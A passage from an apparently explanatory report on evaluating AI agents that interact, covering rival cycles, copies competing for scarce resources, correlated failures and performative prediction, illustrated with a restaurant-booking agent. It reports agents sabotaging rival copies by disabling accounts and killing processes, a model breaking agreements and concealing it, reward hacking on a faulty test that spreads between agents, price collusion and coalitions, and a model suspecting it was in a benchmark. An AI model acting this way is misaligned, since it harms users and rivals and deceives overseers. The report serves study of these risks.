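|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Midday | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Late | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Midday beats Early two tables to one because it gets the noon and evening tables. Late beats Midday by taking morning and evening, and Early beats Late by taking morning and noon. Each agent gets 67 percent of the tables against the agent it beats, 33 percent against the agent it loses to, and an average of 50 percent against a copy of itself, when ties are broken at random.

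An agent's success rate in a mixed population is the average of these figures, weighted by how often it meets each rival. For Early it is

S = 50e + 33m + 67l,

where e, m and l are the shares of Early, Midday and Late among its rivals. The next table gives the results when one agent makes up 60 percent of the rivals and each of the others makes up 20 percent.

| Most common rival | Early | Midday | Late |
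|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 57 | 43 |
| Midday | 43 | 50 | 57 |
| Late | 57 | 43 | 50 |

Each of the three agents comes first in one population, second in another and last in the third, so three companies could each publish an honest test in which its own agent won. With equal numbers of each agent, all three tie at 50 percent. A leaderboard with one rating per agent wrongly implies that a higher-ranked agent will usually beat a lower-ranked one. A table of results for each pair avoids this, and a buyer who knows which rivals are common locally can use it to calculate each agent's average result against them.

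In the same example, an agent that picked one of the three plans at random each day would average 50 percent against any mixture of these rivals. It would never come first in the table above, but it would be the safest choice, because each of the other agents could fall to 33 percent.

Nobody has shown that current models form such a cycle in the Arena. Andon Labs would have to run the models in pairs to look for one, but all three played together in its September round.

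### What a single-agent score would have predicted

Anthropic's other experiments from August 2026 show that how well an agent performs alone is a fairly good guide to how well it performs in a group if the agents don't depend on one another. In one trial, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, whereas agents that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. But they found only 12 of the same flaws, so the separate agents' results indicated how many flaws the group would find there but not which ones.

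The prediction failed badly when agents had to combine what they knew. In a hidden-profile task, four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four have favor the wrong option, and the facts that show this is wrong are divided among them. Each agent therefore has to mention what only it knows, and the others have to take it seriously. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. A single agent with all the facts got nearly every case right, whichever model it ran on. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 percent.

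Most groups did worse than they would have by tossing a coin, which is possible because the shared facts favor the wrong answer. Judged by their solo scores alone, all the models would have seemed equally suitable for the job. The experiment didn't measure how often real groups face evidence arranged like this, so its percentages can't serve as general success rates for teams of agents. Making the agents more trusting wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that readily accepts a lone colleague's information in this task would also tend to believe the liar in the experiment with the scouts.

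In a third experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions, one of which put a chief executive in charge. All the games were bad, but the agents differed in how they handled pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they completed few because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with a relatively large amount of shared work.

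A test of individual coding ability would not have revealed these differences. The acceptance rate alone could also mislead, since agents can raise it by avoiding one another. Such avoidance would be harmless in a collection of unrelated programs but a serious weakness in a game whose parts have to fit together.

Anthropic modeled its last experiment on behavior it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Each model ran 120 four-hour episodes. Mythos 5 agents ended 98 percent of theirs in a truce that all three accepted. Most episodes with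 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

The 98 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 94 to 99.5 percent, but it includes some truces that Mythos agents made only after one of them had won by force and then reversed what it had done. A truce also doesn't mean that every agent completed its task. Only one language could win, so at most a third of the agents could carry out their orders, even if each would have succeeded every time when working alone. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. That may be the best outcome for the organization that owns the program, but two of the three users would count it as a failure.

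All three agents were also copies of one model. A truce depends on every party, so the result doesn't show what a Mythos 5 agent would do if one of its rivals ran on Opus 4.6 and kept escalating. The obvious next experiment is to mix the models and vary how many agents run on each.

Standard audits of conduct have the same limitation. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published Arena results in which Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. After abandoning one of these deals, Opus 5 didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both undercut Kimi K3's prices. Both findings can be correct, because an agent can't break an agreement with a rival in an audit that has no rivals. A company deciding whether to let Opus 5 negotiate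 would have needed the Arena result.

### Simulated and real counterparts

A responsive test is only as accurate as its model of the responses. Even in static tests, simulated users volunteer more information and complain less than people do. In a test that runs for many rounds, such errors can accumulate. Suppose that 1,000 people use the booking agent once a week and that it fails 10 percent of them each week. If half of those it fails stop using it, about 540 users remain after 12 weeks. If only a tenth of the simulated users it fails leave, about 886 remain. The test would then overestimate the agent's share of use, and therefore how strongly restaurants and rivals react, even though its weekly failure rate was correct.

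The simulation therefore needs to match how counterparts respond to changes in the agent, as well as their average behavior. Real and simulated restaurants might both hold back 10 percent of their tables today. If the agent doubled its requests, the real ones might hold back 30 percent while the simulated ones still held back 10. The company can check for this by making the same small change to the agent's behavior in the simulation and in a limited live trial, then comparing how much the counterparts' behavior changes. This is more informative than testing whether a judge can tell simulated messages from real ones, because a convincing message can still express the wrong decision.

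Simulated counterparts can also change how the agent behaves. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and recalled from the paper that each product had a preset price sensitivity and level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly and came 12th. Some of its suspicions were right, since the benchmark includes dishonest suppliers and suppliers that go out of business. The low score may be a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 would treat real suppliers. It might order more boldly from them, or it might treat them as fakes too, which would itself be a reliability problem.

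In late 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of businesses with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales but spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a same-day funeral program printing business that made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business that made four sales and lost $177.

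An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had finished its simulated vending year with an average of $15,515. The contrast doesn't prove the simulation wrong, because 77 hours is a short time to recover startup costs and the businesses were of a different kind. But the simulation preset the level of demand, so it didn't test whether an agent could find customers, as the real businesses had to. Simulated rivals that adapted to the agent wouldn't have tested this either.

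## Measuring what happens when many copies run at once

As a booking agent gains thousands of users, more of the participants it deals with are copies of itself, and its success rate can change even if nobody adapts. Let S(s) be the average success rate of all the copies when they make up a share s of the platform's participants. A reported success rate of 82 percent is the value of S at only one share. The company selling the agent needs to know S at higher shares to tell how far the agent can spread before that figure no longer holds.

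To estimate the curve, testers repeat one test with copies making up different shares of the participants, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. They keep the tables, the agent's version and the total number of participants the same, and replace other participants with copies. If they added copies without removing anyone, they couldn't tell whether success fell because of the copies or the larger crowd. Each share needs several independent batches, because copies in the same batch affect one another. Testers should also record how the other participants do, since an agent can keep a high success rate by taking tables from everyone else. If they run each share with frozen counterparts and again with ones that adapt, they can separate the copies' effect on one another from the reactions of rivals and restaurants.

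Suppose 1,000 people look for a table on a Friday, 50 tables suit the agent's users, and the agent always books before anyone else. Each copy tries to book one of those 50 tables and succeeds if any is still free, so the success rate with n copies is the smaller of 1 and 50/n. If 4 percent of the people use the agent (40 copies), every copy succeeds, but at 20 percent (200 copies) only a quarter do. The success rate is flat up to a share of 5 percent and then drops steeply, so a company that had tested shares of 1, 2 and 4 percent would not see the drop. A platform that tracked only filled tables would miss it too, because all 50 would still be full.

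Now suppose the users would also accept three more groups of 50 tables, at slightly different times or farther from the center. The table gives the success rate in percent for three ways of choosing.

| Copies | All ask for the same 50 tables | Each picks one of the four groups at random | Copies divide evenly among the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 25 | 95 | 100 |
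| 400 | 12.5 | 50 | 50 |

With 200 copies, picking at random does almost as well as a perfect division, because no group is likely to get many more than 50 copies. But there are only 200 tables, so with 400 copies half still fail. The gain also depends on what users accept. If 100 of the 200 users insist on the original 50 tables, only 50 of them can get one, and the overall success rate is at most 75 percent.

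*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measured a similar curve with language models. Eleven agents played the minority game, in which every player privately picks one of two sides each round. Players on the less popular side gain a point, and the others lose one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When only one agent ran on Pro, it scored 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents the advantage was gone, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 points per round less than the Flash-Lite agents.

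The researchers also calculated the share at which the advantage should disappear. Suppose each Flash-Lite agent picks the crowd's favored side with probability ½ + ε, and each Pro agent picks the opposite side with probability q. On average, a Flash-Lite agent then adds 2ε to the favored side's lead and a Pro agent subtracts 2q − 1. If f is the Pro agents' share, the two effects cancel when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives the threshold

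f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

The measured values, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, give a threshold of 0.14, and the advantage vanished at about 0.13. A more reliable model has a higher q, so it reaches the threshold sooner.

The close match is partly luck, because each setting had only two or three runs and the prediction has a 95 percent range of 0.07 to 0.25. The lone agent's advantage could also be due to chance. The reversal with six agents is easier to believe, but it can happen without clever reasoning that backfires, since six out of eleven agents that follow any shared rule will be in the majority whichever side they choose.

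### How alike the copies are

How fast the curve falls depends on how similar the copies' choices are. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at once, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

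Such coincidences are harmless until the copies need the same limited resource. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Most of the requests were presumably repeats, so this ratio isn't a success rate per job. Just 22 such programs would make almost 2.4 million requests in an hour. One program might have caused no trouble, so a test with a single agent could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

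*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 301 people on 12 open questions, such as a request to name any city in the world, and calculated how often two respondents gave the same answer.

| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
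| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The last row is the closest to a search for a free table. In their written reasoning, the models usually discussed picking something obscure, but two copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can still pick the same one. Individual models also differed widely from the average. Even with a reward for differing, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11 percent of the time. These answers date from November 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

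### Failures that happen together

Similarity can do harm even if the average failure rate stays the same, because copies may fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 people use the booking agent every night and each copy fails 5 percent of the time. By the formula for correlated test runs, the standard deviation of the share that fails on a given night is

√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 999ρ) / 1,000),

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. If failures are independent, this is 0.7 percentage points, and the number of users without a table is nearly always between 36 and 64. If ρ is 0.2, it is 9.8 points.

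The larger figure could arise if about 28 users went without a table on 19 nights out of 20 and about 475 did on the other night, which still averages about 50 a night. A telephone team that can find tables for 100 stranded users a night would cope every night if failures were independent, but would be overwhelmed about once every three weeks if they were correlated this way. Testing one copy a thousand times on different nights would give the right average but would not show this risk. To measure it, testers have to run many copies on the same night and repeat that over many nights.

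Adding users doesn't average out the bad nights, just as more runs in a single batch soon stop adding evidence. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the remaining variance a floor. For the booking agent, the standard deviation can't fall below 9.7 points, however many people use it.

Ross and colleagues also varied the share of language-model agents in a simulated market, gradually substituting them for traders who bought and sold at random. The market had one asset, whose true value the researchers controlled. When the agents had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the agents' share rose. In another condition, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average pricing error then increased with the agents' share, reaching five to seven times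 its level with random traders alone. Testing only with accurate information would therefore have missed that adding agents can make prices less accurate. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow bad instructions.

ρ is easy to misjudge from past failures. Two agents may both fail on Fridays just because tables are scarce, and different models might do no better. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed benchmark results and found that much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared after allowing for some questions being harder than others. It also found that if all the models in a sample are alike, the analysis can make the opposite error and mistake their shared weaknesses for hard questions. The company should count joint failures from every cause when planning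 its telephone team, but to find out whether switching models would help, it has to compare copies of its agent with different agents on the same requests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Anderson describes two ways many agents can go wrong at once. Something in a shared environment can affect them all, as the comments did in the simulated market, or one agent's behavior can spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest experiment on behavior spreading between agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

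Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the problem. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Testing a single copy would therefore have badly underestimated how often the agent cheats in a team where one cheat has been accepted.

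Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in only 4 of 68. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

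For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors' previous round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. If agents cheat more on some problems than others, networks working on those problems will have more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbors, even without copying.

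About 80 percent of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, most experiments began with a planted cheat, and every task was a coding problem with one faulty test. Cheating clearly depends on the model. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tried, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. Cheating also seems to depend on memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Booking agents that share notes on tactics might copy a report that duplicate reservations went through, but nobody has tested that.

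### The Flash Crash

A well-documented collapse in an automated market occurred before language-model agents existed. On May 6, 2010, US stock prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) examines the records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when others traded more. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

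The firms that normally stood between buyers and sellers couldn't absorb that much. The 16 most active, which the researchers call high-frequency traders, together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers held at most 1,500. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes as it had on the three previous days. Just before trading stopped, standing offers to buy had fallen below 1 percent of that morning's level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilized when trading resumed.

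Parts of this apply to the booking agent. Restaurants and platforms can also absorb only a limited burst of demand, and a rule such as "check more often when other people are booking" can drive up the activity it responds to, as the selling program did. The high-frequency traders' record also shows that an automated system can behave as usual and still take part in a collapse. But the crash is poor evidence about similar copies. Ross and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithms that synchronized because they shared similar heuristics, whereas the account in *The Flash Crash* starts with one very large program run for one seller. The crash therefore gives more reason to worry about the size of an agent's share than about how alike the copies are.

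### Remedies

Using different models makes failures less correlated, but not independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small open models choose between a right and a wrong answer to each question. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models. They calculated that ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with the lower correlation about 2.2. If the booking agent's failures had these correlations, giving every user a different model would reduce the night-to-night swings by only about 23 percent, because the standard deviation depends on the square root of the correlation ρ.

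Ross and colleagues are more pessimistic. Among seven models, they found that more capable pairs behaved more alike and that sharing a provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, they could have missed a moderate effect, and they compared different models rather than copies of one. Mixing models would probably also give little protection against a shared source of bad information, since all three models in their market simulation went wrong when they read the false comments.

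Randomized timing helps when the problem is too many requests arriving at once. Suppose 200 copies, each acting for a different user, all try to book one of 50 tables at nine o'clock, on a platform that can handle 20 requests a second. If each copy instead waits a random time of up to a minute, the load averages about three requests a second. The platform no longer overloads, but 150 users still don't get a table.

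Randomizing each agent's choice can reduce overload further, provided the agents really randomize. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided each round whether to use a resource with room for one or two. If each had chosen at random, with odds matched to the capacity, they would have overloaded the resource in 26 to 31 percent of rounds. Smaller models overloaded it in 53.8 percent of rounds and larger ones in 72.5 percent, though other settings also differed between the two groups.

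Asking a model to randomize works only partly. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies still agreed 12 percent of the time. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, but the agents rarely followed it. The Pro agents' choices became less correlated at two of the three shares where the researchers could measure this, but the Pro agents didn't regain their advantage, and the lone Pro agent lost its advantage. The study's calculations show that a fixed amount of randomness only moves the threshold, so agents would have to randomize more as their share grows. The booking agent's harness could do this by drawing the random numbers itself and adjusting the amount of randomness to the company's count of active users.

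Rate limits directly reduce floods of requests. A limit of one request a minute would cut the traffic from a program that sends 30 requests a second by a factor of 1,800. But total traffic would still grow with the number of copies, so a platform also needs an overall limit or a queue. The evidence for such controls is thin, because the five-second trading pause in 2010 is a single event and nobody knows what prices would have done without it.

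There is evidence that instructions alone are a weak substitute for enforcement by the environment. Huang, Jiang, Wang and colleagues simulated agents that queued for computing time in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). In 4 of 6 trials, some of the agents formed coalitions to monopolize the cheap hours. Warnings against collusion often failed to prevent it when nothing in the environment enforced them. The experiments used models no newer than GPT-5, so current agents may respond differently.

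A shared protocol could in principle do better than randomness. If the platform numbers the 200 tables and gives each of the 200 copies a different number, every user gets a table. Some rule of this kind is necessary because an agent that knows about the other copies still doesn't know which table to take. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that telling agents they faced a copy of themselves helped in games that rewarded making the same choice but could hurt in games that required different choices. Ballestero and colleagues found that the same information reduced unwanted agreement by only 2 points.

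Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but its own experiments show that communication can worsen outcomes. When three to eight agents sold the same product and had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still coordinated by matching one another's prices through the public listings. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, agents that could talk settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once.

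In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through the shared record, but warnings from honest agents in the networks reduced it. After three rounds, 12 percent of agents were cheating with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them. In a separate experiment with teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record already marked it as accepted. A channel that carries only table assignments is probably safer than an open forum, because it gives agents less opportunity to make price deals or set bad examples.

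After adopting a remedy, the company should measure the whole curve again, because a change that helps when the share is large can do harm when it is small. Choosing at random among the four groups of tables raises the success rate from 25 to 95 percent with 200 copies. With only 40 copies, everyone could have had one of the 50 preferred tables, but random choice sends about 30 of them to other tables.

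## Checking whether behaviour settles, cycles or shifts

When an agent is tested with counterparts that respond to it, its success rate depends on when the testers measure it. Suppose the booking agent starts at 95 percent, and reactions from rivals and restaurants eventually bring it down to 82. If the gap between the current rate and 82 shrinks by a quarter each week, the rate is 91.8 percent after one week, 86.1 after four and 83.3 after eight. A company that stopped testing after a month would overstate the lasting rate by about 4 points. This is the easy case, because the rate moves steadily toward one value. It could instead rise and fall in a cycle, or stay level for months and then drop.

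Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, checked how well early results predict later ones in simulated markets where language models set prices for 200 periods. Lee ranked the 20 runs of each market by profit in periods 51 to 100 and again in periods 151 to 200. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 in some markets but 0.54 in the least predictable one. In a pilot, stopping runs once prices looked settled would have missed some late changes, more for some models than others, so Lee ran every market to the end.

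### What to plot over the rounds

Three agents can each average 82 percent over 12 weeks but behave differently. One stays close to 82 percent every week. Another alternates weekly between 92 and 72. The third gets 90 percent for eight weeks and 66 for the last four, so its users should probably expect about 66 next week. The 12-week average hides these differences, and smoothing can hide them too. A four-week moving average of the alternating agent's results stays at 82 percent.

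A line chart of weekly rates shows all three patterns if each week has enough requests. With 1,000 requests a week, a rate of 82 percent has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from chance alone, so a 2-point difference between weeks is weak evidence of a real change. Testers can also plot each week's rate against the following week's. A settled agent's points form one cluster on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The alternating agent's points form two clusters on opposite sides of the diagonal. The agent whose rate dropped has two clusters on the diagonal and a single point away from it, for the week of the drop.

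The success rate can stay level while a problem develops, so testers should also plot the counterparts' behavior. If restaurants gradually hold back more tables, the agent may keep its rate up by sending more requests, until it exceeds the platform's hourly limit and loses its account. A plot of requests per booking would have shown the increase for weeks beforehand.

Each run needs its own line, because runs may settle at different rates. Testers also need a rule for calling a run settled. Lee calls a run settled if, during the final 50 periods, sellers changed a price by over half a percent of the product's cost in no more than five. Allowing three or ten such periods instead of five changed the number of settled runs by at most four out of 20 in any market. However, no such rule can show that a settled run will stay settled.

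### Predictions that change the outcome

Regularly retraining an agent on recent data creates a loop, because each version affects the data used to train the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out conditions under which such a loop settles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

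Their central device is the distribution map D. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS),

and a model θ_PO is performatively optimal if

θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

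A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model produced, and optimal if no other model would do better when each is tested on the data it would produce itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. For the booking agent, X could be 1 for chain restaurants and −1 for independent ones, and the outcome could be whether a restaurant confirms a request within an hour. Chains are faster anyway, by an amount that depends on μ. The agent also sends more requests to restaurants it expects to be fast, which makes them faster and the others slower, and ε is the strength of this effect.

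The loss is the average squared error. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a model that starts at θ = 0 and retrains on the data from its last deployment changes as follows.

| Model | θ | Predicted for chains | Actual for chains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.10 | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| After two | 0.13 | 63% | 63.9% | 0.2308 |
| After three | 0.139 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.2299 |
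| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

Each retraining sets the new θ to μ + εθ, so the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143. The loss of a deployed model is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. Retraining therefore settles on a model that is not the best one.

The stable model's predictions are correct on average, but the optimal model's are too extreme. It predicts that chains will confirm 75 percent of requests, and they confirm 67.5 percent. Its loss is still lower because its extreme predictions make the two kinds of restaurant behave more differently, which makes them easier to predict. If the company kept retraining it, θ would fall to 0.175 and then move toward 0.143. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. Independent restaurants confirm 32.5 percent of requests under the optimal model and 35.7 percent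 under the stable one, so a user who likes independent restaurants would be better off with the stable model.

A company can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on data from a single deployment and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder because it requires knowing how every other possible model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Retraining on the company's logs may therefore bring no improvement even though a quite different model would do better.

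### When retraining settles

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must also be well behaved in two ways. It must be β-smooth, so that its slope doesn't change abruptly, and γ-strongly convex, so that it curves upward by at least γ everywhere and has one clear minimum.

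If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, each round leaves 30 percent of the distance. The optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ from a stable one, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore nearly as good as the optimal one when the environment reacts weakly, but it can be much worse when the environment reacts strongly.

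Retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that it stops being the fastest. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and retraining more often only makes them alternate faster. Each prediction has a squared error of 1, whereas always predicting ½ would give an error of only 0.25.

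### Stability for any reaction

The condition on sensitivity excludes abrupt reactions, such as a platform suspending accounts that exceed an hourly limit. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (February 2026) prove a guarantee that doesn't need this condition and holds for any distribution map. It applies to online algorithms, which update after every round, if their regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than the number of rounds T). With suitable losses, these include retraining on all past data and gradient descent, which changes a model in small steps.

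Suppose such an algorithm deploys models θ₁ to θ_T, and a mixture picks one of them uniformly at random each time. On the data this mixture produces, its expected loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most Regret_T/T. This bound shrinks toward zero as T grows. For gradient descent with a convex loss, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

In the example that alternates endlessly, a model that starts at 0 and retrains on all outcomes so far predicts 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. Here the mixture also approaches the optimum. That isn't true in general, and Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with examples in which the stable solution has the highest loss of all.

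The guarantee covers only the mixture, not the last model, which a company would normally keep. It also uses ordinary regret rather than policy regret, so even the booking agent that got its account blocked on its first day would count as stable.

The result for the mixture also holds only if counterparts react to whichever model is drawn. In Farina and Perdomo's example, a school system uses predictions to decide which students get help, and each student responds to the prediction about them. Restaurants are more likely to react to the total traffic from all versions of the agent. A second theorem allows the data to depend on the whole history of deployments, but it covers only the models the company has already deployed. Over those T rounds, no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the data that actually occurred, but the success rate could still have gone up and down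 throughout. There is also no guarantee that a company's updates, such as switching to a new language model or rewriting its agent's instructions, have low regret.

### Memory, several learners and reinforcement learning

The basic theory assumes that the environment reacts to each model at once and forgets earlier ones. Farina and Perdomo describe a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the data change gradually:

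D_t = (1 − κ)D_{t−1} + κD(θ_t).

With κ = 0.25 and one round per week, this gives the booking agent's slow fall from 95 percent toward 82. After one week, three quarters of the data still reflect earlier conditions. The environment takes about eight weeks to complete 90 percent of its reaction.

When several companies retrain at once, each is part of the others' environment. Farina and Perdomo report a condition from Narang and colleagues under which they all settle. The square root of the sum of the ρᵢ² must be less than 1, where ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ is the factor for company i. Three companies with a factor of 0.5 each meet this condition, but four don't, although each would settle alone. Four might still settle together, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Farina and Perdomo's own guarantee doesn't require such a limit, but for several learners it covers a mixture over their joint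 history.

Agents choose actions as well as making predictions. Kehrenberg and colleagues show that performative prediction is a special case of a Markov decision process in which each action is the choice of a model to deploy. The theory therefore fits a company's series of releases better than the steps an agent takes during one booking. For an agent that learns from its own rewards, the relevant field is reinforcement learning. Q-learning, one of its simplest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching state s′, it updates the estimate to

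(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future rewards. In a fixed environment, Q-learning finds the best policy under certain conditions. But Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain that these results fail when several such learners interact, because each one's environment changes as the others learn. Nobody can guarantee in advance that they will settle, so researchers have to run them and look.

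### More than one resting place

Even if behavior always settles, it may not always settle in the same place. Suppose restaurants decide each week whether to offer tables to agents. Each one asks three others what they did last week and copies the majority. If a share x offered tables last week, the share this week is

3x² − 2x³,

the chance that at least two of the three did. The table shows the percentage of restaurants that offer tables, from two starting points.

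| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
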